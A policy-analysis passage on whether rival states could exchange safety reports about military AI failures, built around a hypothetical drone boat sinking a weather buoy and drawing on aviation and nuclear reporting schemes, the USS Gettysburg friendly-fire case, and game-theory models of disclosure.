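Serious civil accidents go through a different process, which gives several states rights in one inquiry. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules. The state where the aircraft came down leads the inquiry. The airline's home state and the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built may each appoint a representative, who can examine the wreckage, see the evidence and attend the reading of the flight recorders. These states also receive the draft report and normally have 60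 days to comment. If the lead state rejects a comment, the state that made it can have it published with the report. The inquiry's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and it is not allowed to apportion blame.

These rights have applied between enemies. On 8 January 2020, Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. For three days it denied having hit the aircraft. The United States had a right to take part in Iran's inquiry because the airliner was a Boeing, and an American investigator attended when French experts extracted the data from the flight recorders in Paris that July. Iran's investigators reported that the missile unit had moved without realigning its equipment, so the airliner's heading appeared wrong by more than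 100 degrees.

That is a lot to tell an adversary about how an unintended engagement happened. But Canada's transportation safety board complained that Iran's final report in 2021 did not explain the underlying reasons for the launch. The annex covers civil aircraft and gave foreign investigators no right to question the missile battery's crew. It also bars investigations from assigning blame, but Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain still sued Iran at the International Court of Justice in 2023.

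If State A and State B applied the annex's rules to the sinking of the weather buoy, each would claim the right to lead the investigation, because both claim the water where it happened. They would need a rule that doesn't depend on sovereignty, perhaps two co-chairs or a lead that alternates between them.

### Candour inside the armed forces

Armed forces encourage witnesses to talk by keeping their statements confidential, a protection Americans call *safety privilege*. After a serious crash, the US Air Force can hold two inquiries. A safety board works first and can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline or sue them. A separate accident board then gathers its own evidence for commanders, families and courts, and publishes its findings. It may use the wreckage and the flight data but not the confidential statements. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the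 Air Force did not have to release such statements under the Freedom of Information Act.

ASRS conceals the identity of the person who files a report. With safety privilege, the safety board knows which mechanic it interviewed, but the privilege restricts how others may use the mechanic's statements. A commander can still punish the mechanic if separate evidence shows misconduct.

Confidential reporting is the part of civilian practice that carries over most easily to military AI, because each state can adopt it alone. An analyst who pasted a chatbot's false claim into an intelligence report has good reason to keep quiet, and a government can't tell a rival about an error that its own staff have hidden. But a witness who was promised that a statement would stay with safety staff may not expect a summary of it to reach a rival government, and if one did, later witnesses would be more guarded.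 A safety report for a rival would therefore have to rely on evidence such as logs, recordings and tests that engineers have repeated, and leave out witness testimony.

### Reactors in East and West

Aviation's reporting systems have spread across borders but remain separate. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both China and Taiwan among those with systems based on the American model. The organisers meet and compare information, but Chinese pilots still file their reports in China. Nuclear power has gone further, because operators in rival countries exchange reports with each other.

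The nuclear power industry too had missed warnings. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. In March 1979, the same valve failure and misreading there led to about half the core melting. American operators set up a joint institute that year to share such experience.

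The Soviet Union had kept similar knowledge from its own people. In 1975 a Chernobyl-type reactor near Leningrad partially melted down, and staff at other plants learned little about it. In 1983 tests at Ignalina in Lithuania revealed the control-rod fault that contributed to the Chernobyl explosion in 1986. The designers told the other plants about the fault but did not fix the rods before the explosion.

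After Chernobyl, nuclear operators from both Cold War blocs founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. Its members are the companies and state bodies that run reactors, so plant managers can deal with each other without going through a foreign ministry. WANO has centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Members send it accounts of events, and it circulates the lessons. It also arranges peer reviews, in which a team from other plants spends a few weeks observing a plant and gives its managers a confidential report.

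The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) cannot fine anyone or close a reactor. Its members listen to each other because an accident at one plant can lead governments to close others. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors within months, although none of them had failed.

Governments run a parallel exchange, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly wealthy democracies, began it around 1980. The IAEA soon joined, which opened the system to other countries, and India and Pakistan both belong. Each participant has a national coordinator, often in the nuclear regulator, who chooses events with lessons for others and writes up the sequence, causes and remedies. The system is separate from the duty to give urgent warning, which states accepted after Chernobyl.

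The reports name the plant, but they stay candid because only participants may read the full text. Outsiders get a general summary every few years. Participants file on the order of a hundred reports a year, far fewer than ASRS receives, but a specialist has already judged each one worth sending. The public summaries show that similar failures keep recurring, so filing a report does not guarantee that other plants will change anything.

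The war in Ukraine strained both exchanges. The NEA suspended Russia in May 2022, but Russia remained in the IAEA, through which states outside the NEA take part in the reporting system. The reports are restricted, so outsiders can't tell whether Russia now sends fewer reports or omits more from them. WANO did not expel the Russian operator, and Ukraine's operator moved its membership from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre. Russia seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Europe's largest, in March 2022 and later assigned it to a Russian company. Ukraine does not accept this, so the two sides disagree about who should report for the plant.

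The body of like-minded governments excluded Russia, while the operators' association and the agency with near-universal membership kept it as a member. This evidence comes from only one war and three organisations, but it favours an exchange whose membership does not depend on political approval.

The nuclear example still makes the prospects for military AI look better than they are. A plant in Ohio loses no customers when one in Ukraine runs better, and the improvement makes both safer from public anger. But a navy may one day have to fight a rival's drone boats, so it has reason not to help improve them. Nuclear operators also mostly want to keep embarrassing details from the press and the public, which they can do by letting only members read the reports. Two rival armed forces would want to keep those details from each other, and the same rule would let each read the other's reports.

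### Nobody can pardon a state

The FAA can protect a pilot who reports a mistake because it has the power to punish the pilot and can choose not to. No authority has that power over two rival states. If state A admits that its software sank state B's buoy, B could promise not to demand compensation or use the admission in court. But B could break that promise, and it would not bind a third country whose sailors had been hurt. Nobody at the aviation agency in Montreal could have stopped the four governments that sued Iran.

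Even a promise that B kept would not fully protect A. The FAA waives a fine or a suspension, both of which it controls. But B's officers cannot promise to forget that A's boats misidentify floating objects in low sun, and they would be negligent not to plan around it.

### Two senders, or ten

Hiding the sender, the other way to protect a state, fails when there are only two participants, because B knows which reports it wrote and can infer that A wrote the rest. NASA's precautions, masking names and destroying the originals, would not help.

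If ten participants had equal fleets and were equally willing to report, B would have only a one-in-nine chance of guessing who had sent a report that was not its own. But military fleets are far from equal. Suppose the ten states have 100 drone boats between them: A has 40, B has 28, and the other eight have four each. If every boat is equally likely to fail and every state is equally likely to report a failure, B can calculate the probability that A sent a report by dividing the number of A's boats that fit the report's description by the total number that fit it, excluding B's own.

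| What the report discloses | Boats that fit, without B's | Chance that A sent it |
|---|---|---|
| A drone boat misidentified an object | 72 | 56% |
| The boat was armed (A and two small states have such boats) | 48 | 83% |
| It could fire without asking an operator (A and one small state) | 44 | 91% |

A's reluctance to report would lower these figures. If A reported only half as often as the others, B's first estimate would fall from 56 to 38 per cent, but the two added details would still raise it to 83 per cent. B also has satellites and spies, and may know that A kept its boats in port the week after the failure.

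Alliances make it easier to guess which state filed a report, so ten states in two camps come close to being only two participants. If four of the small states are B's allies and privately tell B that a report is not theirs, only 56 boats could be the source, even before B considers the report's details, and A's share of them rises to 71 per cent. If the other four small states are A's allies, B then knows that the failure happened on A's side, which may be all it wants to know.

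Releasing reports in a yearly batch would hide their link to events that B has seen, but neither that nor a neutral receiver would increase the number of possible senders. Removing more detail would help, but an engineer needs the details "armed", "without asking an operator" and "in low sun" to reproduce the fault. NASA can usually remove the pilot's identity and keep the lesson, but when a report concerns a distinctive weapon, the lesson itself points to the owner.

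A report is more likely to stay anonymous when many states use the part that failed. If seven of the ten states use the same commercial camera or build on the same freely available AI model, a report that this component mistakes a buoy for an attacker could have come from any of the seven, as long as it doesn't describe the boat.

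## What would a report reveal about how a military operates?

If State A cannot hide that it wrote a report, it has to consider what State B could learn from it. Suppose A has finished investigating the patrol boat that sank the weather buoy and has written this safety report for B.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 14 May, 06:50, with coordinates in the disputed waters |
| System and software version | Armed patrol boat, recognition software 4.2 |
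| Mission | Keep small craft away from a survey ship |
| Sensor conditions | Low sun, short waves |
| Autonomy setting | Free to fire at fast-approaching craft without asking an operator |
| Human response time | Operator disabled the gun 95 seconds after the first shot |
| Cause | Software took a small floating object with a mast for a fast attack craft |
| Containment | All boats of this type now need an operator's approval to fire |
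| Repair | New software on every boat within six weeks |

The US Navy has published a longer document of this kind about its own forces. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew ejected, and the other passed a plane length or two behind its target. The Navy released its investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship missile from Yemen's Houthi movement.

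The cruiser's Aegis system automates much of its target tracking and weapons control, but it is not AI in the modern sense. The investigators mostly blamed the captain, though they also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Navy published four investigations that day and redacted this one the most. Even so, an adversary could learn something from it under most of the headings in A's report.

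### Position, version and mission

B already knows the time and place, because its buoy stopped transmitting at that moment. The exact time still has some value, since B can check what its receivers recorded that morning and learn which radio and radar signals come from this type of boat.

A series of reports would reveal more than a single report. Ten reported positions over a year would show B where A sends its boats and how often. The *Gettysburg* investigation disclosed that the cruiser had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. An adversary could conclude that the group's air-defence commander is often away.

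B could use the version number to work out how fast A updates its fleet. A's engineers found the fault on the test range a week before the shooting. If another report in August still lists version 4.2, B will know that A needs more than three months to install a fix. The version number would do little to improve B's own safety unless B runs the same software.

Some proposals would have states share much more than a number. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short plan for advanced AI in general, would have each government send its account of the failure with a model card, a document in which developers describe what a model is for, how well it performs and where it does badly. A weapon's model card could easily reveal more than the rest of the report.

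The mission entry gives B a clue to A's *rules of engagement*, the orders that govern when forces may shoot. B learns that A thinks the survey ship is worth guarding with an armed boat, and that the boat's job was to keep small craft away. The entry adds almost nothing to the safety lesson, because the buoy would have looked the same on any mission, unless A had set the software to flag more objects as suspicious during guard missions.

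### Sensors and supervision

Low sun and short waves are part of the failure mode, so B's engineers need to know about them to repeat the test. But B's naval officers can also learn from them when A's boats detect objects poorly. The *Gettysburg* investigation contains a similar detail. The ship's helicopter was landing at the time, and TWZ reports that the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the missiles were fired.

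B cannot see the autonomy setting from outside, so it would learn it from this entry. After several reports, B could map where A lets its boats fire on their own. Some of that disclosure may suit A. If B's captains know that A's boats shoot at craft approaching fast, they can slow down. Horowitz and Scharre suggested in their 2021 paper for CNAS that a state could announce how its autonomous vessels behave, for instance that they fire only when fired upon. But if A had announced that, the report on the buoy would prove the announcement wrong.

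The response time shows how closely A supervises its boats. A single time of 95 seconds means little, but if five reports all give times between one and two minutes, B knows roughly how long a boat can act before a person steps in. B may also learn how A monitors the boats. An operator who noticed the shooting on live video must have had a good link to the boat, while one who noticed it from the ammunition count probably did not.

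Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the officer in charge of the American carrier group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute. Any navy could conclude from this that its officers should practise giving the order, even without knowing the exact delay.

### Containment and repair

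A's new rule that an operator must approve every shot is good news for B's sailors, but it also means A's boats will react more slowly for six weeks and won't be able to react at all without their radio links. The repair entry gives the date when that period ends.

In the *Gettysburg* case, the most useful fact for an adversary came from a press briefing. The ship's system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had failed repeatedly, and a Navy officer told reporters that the underlying software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". Officials said they had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shooting and that the work was still under way. Anyone following the case therefore learned that other ships had shared the fault and that some might still have it.

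### Forty copies of one mistake

Faults in AI systems are shared across a fleet more uniformly than human mistakes are. Suppose state A has 40 boats with human crews, and its rival B guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance that low sun would fool any given crew. B would expect about two crews to make the mistake. If the boats instead run identical software, and B thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that low sun would fool it, the expected number is still two, but the real number is probably close to either none or 40.

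A report that one human crew had sunk a buoy would barely change B's estimate of how many of the other 39 would do the same. If the software had sunk it, B would raise that estimate from two boats to nearly all of them. Boats with older cameras or dirty lenses might behave differently, but A could not rely on that.

Mechanical parts can also fail across a fleet, but a rival can influence what a camera sees more easily than it can make a fuel pump crack. Once A has described the trigger, the rival may be able to use it against every boat until A repairs the software. That repair may also take longer than in a program with fixed rules, where an engineer can find the bad rule and change it. When software has learned from examples, engineers usually have to retrain it and repeat the tests, and they may fix the error for buoys but not for some similar object.

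Researchers on civilian AI call the wider problem algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation and still leave the organisations collectively worse off, because they all make the same errors.

Buying from several suppliers may help less than A would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some models may have seen some of the answers in training, which would distort the figures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that as models become more capable, their mistakes grow more alike.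 *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain, and warns against treating the number of suppliers as a measure of diversity.

These experiments used language models that answered questions. Recognition software that two navies have trained on their own secret pictures might have much less in common. If B's boats share the fault, A's report is a more valuable warning to B, and B has less reason to exploit a weakness that A could exploit in return. But A has to decide whether to send the report without knowing whether B has the same problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for governments and AI companies, ranks information-sharing on incidents, near-misses and other threats second in importance, and notes that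 organisations now mostly learn about AI failure modes in isolation.

### What four failures add up to

B can also learn from the number of reports, even if each one is vague. Suppose A reports four failures in a year. B has tracked ten of A's boats by radar and estimates that each spent 2,000 hours at sea that year, or 20,000 hours in total. B's simplest estimate would be one failure per 5,000 hours at sea.

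Four is a small number, so luck could have made it higher or lower. The usual way to allow for this is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each count when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the true average were 1.09 failures per 20,000 hours, four or more would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and four or fewer would be equally rare if it were 10.24. Dividing 20,000 by these two averages gives a 95 per cent interval from roughly one failure per 18,350 hours to one per 1,950.

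For a patrol of 100 hours, B's best estimate of the chance of a failure is therefore 2 per cent, but anything from about 0.5 to 5 per cent is plausible, which is too wide a range for much planning. The estimate becomes more precise with each year of honest reporting. If B eventually counts 40 failures in 200,000 hours, the best estimate stays the same, but the plausible range narrows to between one failure per 7,000 hours and one per 3,700 hours.

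The calculation probably overstates how much B knows. Copies of the same software fail for the same reason, so failures may cluster when the light is bad, and the true uncertainty is wider than the Poisson interval. B also counts only the failures that A reports. If A withholds half of its failures, the real rate is twice what B calculates.

Without the hours, B cannot calculate a failure rate. Four failures could mean one per 500 hours in a small fleet or one per 50,000 in a large one. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes crash counts for cars with automated driving but does not adjust them for the number of vehicles or the miles they drove, because the manufacturers hold that information. It warns that the counts cannot be used to compare manufacturers' safety. A could likewise leave the hours out of its reports. This would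 hide the failure rate quite well for tests on its own ranges, but less well for boats on patrol, which B can follow by radar.

### Transparency against security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, although doing so would save both sides money, because the openness that would reassure a rival could also help it to attack. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but states rarely offer this.

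They set this out in a model with one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Let *τ* be the probability that the watching state detects forbidden arming. An agreement needs *τ* to reach some minimum, *τ*<sub>min</sub>, or the first state will be tempted to cheat. Inspections raise *τ*, but they also show the watching state where bases are weak and what else they contain. Above some maximum, *τ*<sub>max</sub>, the watching state would do better to attack or build up its own forces with this knowledge than to keep the agreement. An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if

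*τ*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *τ*<sub>max</sub>.

Suppose a state needs a 70 per cent chance of catching a rival that cheats, but inspections that give it more than a 60 per cent chance would reveal too much about the rival's military. No level of inspection will satisfy both states, but they can still reach an agreement if the first can get to 70 per cent with its own spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman explain the naval treaties between the world wars this way. Governments limited large warships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, but could not agree on limits for armies and aircraft, which would have required inspectors.

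Their clearest case of a severe trade-off is Iraq before 2003. To prove that he had no forbidden weapons, Saddam Hussein would have had to open his palaces and the security office that had helped to hide the weapons programmes. That office also guarded him, and the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Both had come to reject "anytime, anywhere" inspections, so American negotiators proposed inspecting a single factory, using a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

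Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness and note that they "may enable unintended inferences about undisclosed information". A rival would make such an inference if it estimated response times from five reports. But an incident report does not verify a limit on weapons, so it has no *τ*<sub>min</sub> in the strict sense. B can benefit from one good lesson even if A withholds ten other failures, although B may doubt A for withholding them. An exchange can therefore start with far less openness than an arms treaty needs.

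How much openness a report requires depends on its purpose. A notification concerns an event that B mostly saw for itself, so its demands resemble those of the limits on warships. A safety report must give B's engineers enough detail to reproduce the failure, so it comes much closer to revealing A's secrets.

Coe and Vaynman also explain that how mild the trade-off is depends on which other secrets a state keeps in the same place as the thing it has to show. The mission and the response time are such secrets, but A can leave them out of the report because they aren't part of the lesson. A can't leave out the trigger, because it is both the lesson and the weakness, and no equivalent of the sensor at the missile factory can let B learn one without the other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls a trusted computing system that satisfies both requirements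 an unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge, even for checking limits on military AI.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extended the argument to 24 kinds of military technology. They found that agreements almost never emerged where a technology, such as drones or cyber weapons, was hard to tell from its civilian version and also had many uses across the armed forces. The second condition matters far more for incident reports, which do not require anyone to tell a military boat from a civilian one. If A also uses the boat's recognition software in its aircraft and missiles, a report on a sunken buoy reveals information about those systems too. Reports on a system with one narrow use would expose less.

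In their 2019 model, Coe and Vaynman assume that openness cannot help the state that opens up, because the state would already have revealed anything it gained by revealing. This fits incident reports badly. A safety report from A can help A by helping B prevent mistakes, since A's property is what B's boats are most likely to shoot at by mistake. On Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, A's silence so far would mean that it expects to lose more than it gains from reporting. A could also be silent because nobody in its navy has ever had the job of weighing the two.

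The severity of the trade-off also may not by itself determine whether adversaries reach an agreement. In a 2026 book, Vaynman links such agreements to political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, which can make governments accept either light or intensive monitoring.

### Would an admission invite pressure?

A's report on the buoy could lead B's captains to keep their distance or to come closer. They would learn from the stated cause that A's boats sometimes shoot at harmless objects, which is a good reason to stay away. But they would also learn from the containment measure that the boats now wait for permission to fire. Like a failure to recognise attackers, that delay gives the captains less to fear and might make them bolder.

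The British Admiralty worried about this sort of pressure in 1932, when governments were discussing inspections as part of a disarmament treaty. In papers that Coe and Vaynman quote, it admitted that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to help France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would also show France how little the promise was worth. A's allies might likewise read a report on its boats and wonder how far to rely on the boats.

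This is evidence of what officials feared, not of what an enemy did with an admission. William Odom's worry after the 1979 NORAD alarm was also only a fear, and the harm he had in mind was political.

Disclosing a repaired fault can also make a navy look stronger. At the *Gettysburg* briefing, officials stressed how quickly their contractors had learned to correct Aegis software during the fighting in the Red Sea. An adversary who believes this may conclude that any weakness it finds in an American ship will soon be fixed. But the Navy waited a year to publish, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when a state admits a fault it cannot yet fix.

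### How much of this is secret?

A rival may already know some of what a report contains. Before the Navy published its investigation, an account by the pilot of the downed jet had reached social media, so readers who had seen it learned less from the official report. Likewise, A should count only what a report would add to B's knowledge, which is hard because A does not know what B knows. B also gains when a report confirms something it already suspects. Its analysts might suspect from a single sunken buoy that glare was to blame, and A's report would make them sure.

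A can also protect a secret by delaying the report. If it waits until July, once its boats have new software, the trigger should no longer work. But any boat that missed the update would remain vulnerable, as would boats that A had sold to an ally. B can still learn from an old fault what A's testers tend to overlook.

Other lessons can be shared without details of the system. For example, a state could advise others to test recognition software on small floating objects in low sun without naming the boat, the software version or the mission. Horowitz and Scharre proposed that states publish how they test military AI without publishing technical specifics. They compared this to American policy on legal reviews of new weapons, in which the United States urges other countries to conduct such reviews but does not share its own. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals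 Cooperate?* (2025) similarly suggests that rivals share only high-level protocols and standards for protecting AI models against theft.

General lessons are safer to send, but they can be too obvious to help. B's engineers surely know that glare confuses cameras. They may not know that glare, short waves and a mast together make the system mistake a buoy for an attack craft, and A would rather keep that combination secret. Allies face the same difficulty. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what the British and American AI security institutes should send to partner institutes in other countries. It warns that detailed reports on cyber incidents at AI companies could leak the companies' vulnerabilities, and suggests that less detailed reports might be acceptable.

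### Which fields are worth sending?

The table below ranks the fields of the buoy report by how far their safety value to B exceeds their intelligence value, with the best candidates for sharing at the top. The ratings are rough judgements and could differ for another system or failure. They also don't account for A's classification law, which might forbid A to send some fields whatever their value.

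| Rank | Field | Safety value | Intelligence value | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair | High | Low once complete | B can copy the remedy |
| 2 | Sensor conditions | High | Medium until the repair | B needs them to repeat the test |
| 3 | Cause | High | High until the repair | The lesson is also the weakness |
| 4 | Time and place | Low | Low | B saw the event |
| 5 | Autonomy setting | Medium | High | Helps captains keep clear, but exposes the rules of engagement |
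| 6 | Containment | Medium | High while it lasts | Reassures B, but shows when the boats are slower to fire |
| 7 | Human response time | Medium | High | Shows how closely A supervises |
| 8 | System and software version | Low | High | Of use to B only if it runs the same software |
| 9 | Mission | Low | High | The buoy looks the same on any mission |

Regulators have already sorted fields this way for cars. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. They may claim confidentiality for only three items: the name of the automation version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA reasons that the rest is widely available from the police and from crash databases, much as B already has the time and place from its own radar.

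The second and third items correspond roughly to sensor conditions and cause, which rank near the top for safety. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer group, objected that companies can black out the written account, since researchers need it to understand how a crash happened. Carmakers are worried about competitors rather than military attack, but the entries they are allowed to hide include the most useful ones. Fields that matter less for safety are easier to drop. NHTSA shortened its crash form by removing items that were not critical to safety, according to a notice in the Federal Register. A could omit the mission and the version from its report with little loss to B's engineers.

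For the earlier fault on the test range, time and place would fall to the bottom of the ranking, because B could learn from them when and where A tests its boats. The response time would become almost harmless, because the speed at which an engineer beside the gun responds during a test shows nothing about supervision on patrol. The cause would be as useful to B's engineers as before, but sending it before any boat had fired would harm A more, because B would have had no reason to look for the weakness.

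## Would a rival report honestly, and would it be believed?

State A can keep quiet about the fault on its test range, so it will report such a near-miss only if it expects to gain from it. After the sinking of the buoy, A will surely offer an explanation, but State B has no particular reason to believe it.

### The price of a hidden near-miss

A small model with invented numbers shows what A has to weigh. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance over the next year that this fault, in A's boats or in similar ones that B runs, leads to an armed clash. If A reports the fault, B's engineers can fix it in their own boats, and B's captains will find it easier to recognise a malfunction when they see one. The chance falls to 1 per cent. A clash would cost A 1,000 units, so the report saves A 10 units on average. But B might exploit the weakness, which costs A 6 units, and B's boats will also work better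 in a war, which costs A another 3. A comes out ahead by 1:

(0.02 − 0.01) × 1,000 − 6 − 3 = 1

If A loses 8 units to exploitation instead of 6, reporting leaves it 1 unit worse off. It will keep quiet unless B gives it something worth more than 1 unit in return.

Small errors in the estimates can reverse the result. If the report cut the risk to 1.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it would save only 8 units, and A would lose 1 even with exploitation at 6. Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare clash that precisely, so the office that argues with more confidence may prevail. That is unlikely to be the safety office, because officers who sail with the boats can describe in detail how an enemy would use the fault, while nobody can show that a report prevented a clash.

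A could repair its boats before reporting. If that reduced the harm from exploitation from 8 units to 2, A would gain 5 units by reporting, provided the report still prevented as many clashes. B's boats would remain dangerous in the meantime.

Suppose B has a separate fault and could report it in return. Its report would lower the risk of a clash by another percentage point, which is worth 10 units to each side. Each state loses 11 units by making its own report: 8 from exploitation and 3 from having a more capable rival. The table shows A's results, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

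| | B reports | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | +9 | −1 |
| A keeps quiet | +10 | 0 |

Both states do better if both report than if neither does. But whatever B does, A gets 1 unit more by keeping quiet, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma. One possible way out, if the two states expect to face the choice every year, is for each to make its next report depend on the other's last one. The table leaves out what A could gain by exploiting B's fault, but including it would raise both figures in the "B reports" column equally and so would not change A's choice.

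A crisis changes every term in the calculation. Suppose the chance of a clash is now 10 per cent and B may be fighting A's boats next week. A would then lose 40 units if B exploited the information, and 6 units from facing a more capable rival. The result depends on how fast B can use the information.

| Invented case | Saved by fewer clashes | Exploitation | More capable rival | Result for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
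| Calm, lower risk of exploitation | 10 | 6 | 3 | +1 |
| Calm, higher risk of exploitation | 10 | 8 | 3 | −1 |
| Crisis, B can act the same day | 50 | 40 | 6 | +4 |
| Crisis, B needs weeks | 5 | 40 | 6 | −41 |

If A warned B to keep its ships 500 metres away from A's boats in low sun, B's captains could act the same day, and that might halve the risk. A description of the fault would hardly reduce the risk in time, because B's engineers would first have to reproduce the fault. A might therefore still send warnings in a crisis after it had stopped sending safety reports. But B could suspect that a warning was a trick to clear its ships from the area.

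The model also leaves out domestic public opinion. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on how error-prone people thought the weapons were compared with human-operated ones. A government that admits a fault to its rival risks its own public hearing of it and turning against the whole programme. This risk probably matters more to elected governments, though defence ministries everywhere have budgets to protect.

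### Silence, omission and lies

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if a buyer knows a seller has test results and cannot fake them, the buyer will take a refusal to show them as a sign that they are bad. Sellers with the best results therefore show them, then those with the next best, until only the worst stay silent. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this process can stop early if the buyer does not know whether the seller has any results.

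Dye's case resembles the fault on the test range. B cannot tell a navy that had no near-misses this year from one that had twelve and hid them, so A loses little by staying silent. After the buoy incident, however, B knows that A has something to explain and will hold its silence against it.

A can also mislead B with true reports. It could send only the faults it can blame on the weather or a supplier, which would give B the wrong idea of where A's problems lie. The Soviet account of Chernobyl misled in this way by putting too much blame on the operators.

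A might also lie outright. It could describe a weakness that its boats do not have, so that B plans attacks that will fail, or recommend a repair that makes B's software worse. But B can check part of a safety report without trusting A, by testing its own boats in the conditions described. If they make the same mistake, B has learned something useful whatever A's motives were. If they do not, B cannot tell whether A lied or has different software. B can therefore use A's reports to improve its own boats long before it can rely on them to judge A's boats.

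### Safer or stronger?

The 3 units for a more capable rival represent a question Horowitz and Scharre left open in their 2021 CNAS paper, whether a rival's reliable AI is more dangerous than its unreliable AI. They propose withholding technical details and choosing the subjects of joint research carefully. They don't claim this removes the problem, and it probably can't, because they also argue that good testing is part of building effective weapons.

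The paper's best argument for helping a rival comes from its discussion of competitive pressure. A state that fears its rival will field a new weapon first may cut its testing short, and the rival may then do the same. The paper's example is Germany in the Second World War, which moved money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters that did not mature until after the war. A state that knows its rival tests thoroughly has less reason to rush.

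However, the harm A expects from a stronger rival depends heavily on how likely A thinks a deliberate war is. Suppose A would lose an extra 60 units in such a war if B's boats had better software. If A puts the chance of war at 5 per cent, the expected loss is the 3 units in the model. At 20 per cent it is 12, which is more than the 10 units the report saves, so A would keep quiet even if B could not exploit the fault. The states most likely to fight each other may therefore be the least willing to share reports that would make the other safer.

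The type of fault also matters. If A helps B stop its boats from shooting at buoys, it mainly prevents peacetime incidents, though B will also waste less ammunition in a war. If A explains how to tell a warship from a decoy, B's weapons become more effective but hardly any safer. A cautious state could report faults that make a weapon fire when nobody wants it to, and withhold reports of those that make it miss.

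The United States has faced a similar choice over the coded locks that stop unauthorised people from firing a nuclear weapon. In 1962 an American official described the idea in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt it. The speech revealed little about the design of American weapons. In the 1990s the United States reportedly turned down a Chinese request for the technology itself, for fear that sharing it would reveal too much about those weapons.

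Competing firms face the same conflict, and research on them yields no general rule. Xavier Vives (1984) modelled two firms that sell similar products and each have private information about demand. He found that each does best to withhold its information if they compete by choosing how much to produce, but to share it if they compete by setting prices. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn (2003) studied the sharing of computer security information, which is closer to a safety report. They found that sharing can give firms the same protection for less money, but that each firm is tempted to use what the others send and hold back its own. The table above shows the same temptation with higher stakes.

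### An objection from China

A state can also see safety measures as favouring a rival that operates close to its territory. In June 2023, at a defence conference in Singapore, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, was asked about dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. The day before, a Chinese warship had cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. Li answered that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft not to come near China's waters and airspace. His answer implies that rules for safer encounters mainly help the side that approaches. If encounters are less risky, the United States, which has the stronger navy, can watch the Chinese coast more easily, and China loses one means of discouraging it.

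As an invented example, suppose American ships and aircraft approach China's coast 100 times a year, and each approach has a 0.02 per cent chance of a clash. The yearly risk is then about 2 per cent. Exchanging reports with China halves the risk of each approach. If the United States then feels safe enough to make 200 approaches a year, the yearly risk returns to about 2 per cent, and China faces twice as many approaches.

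Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution* summarises a talk by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, who argued that leaders may start confrontations more readily with drones because no crew is at risk. He thinks this makes conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. A safety agreement might have a much weaker effect than removing crews.

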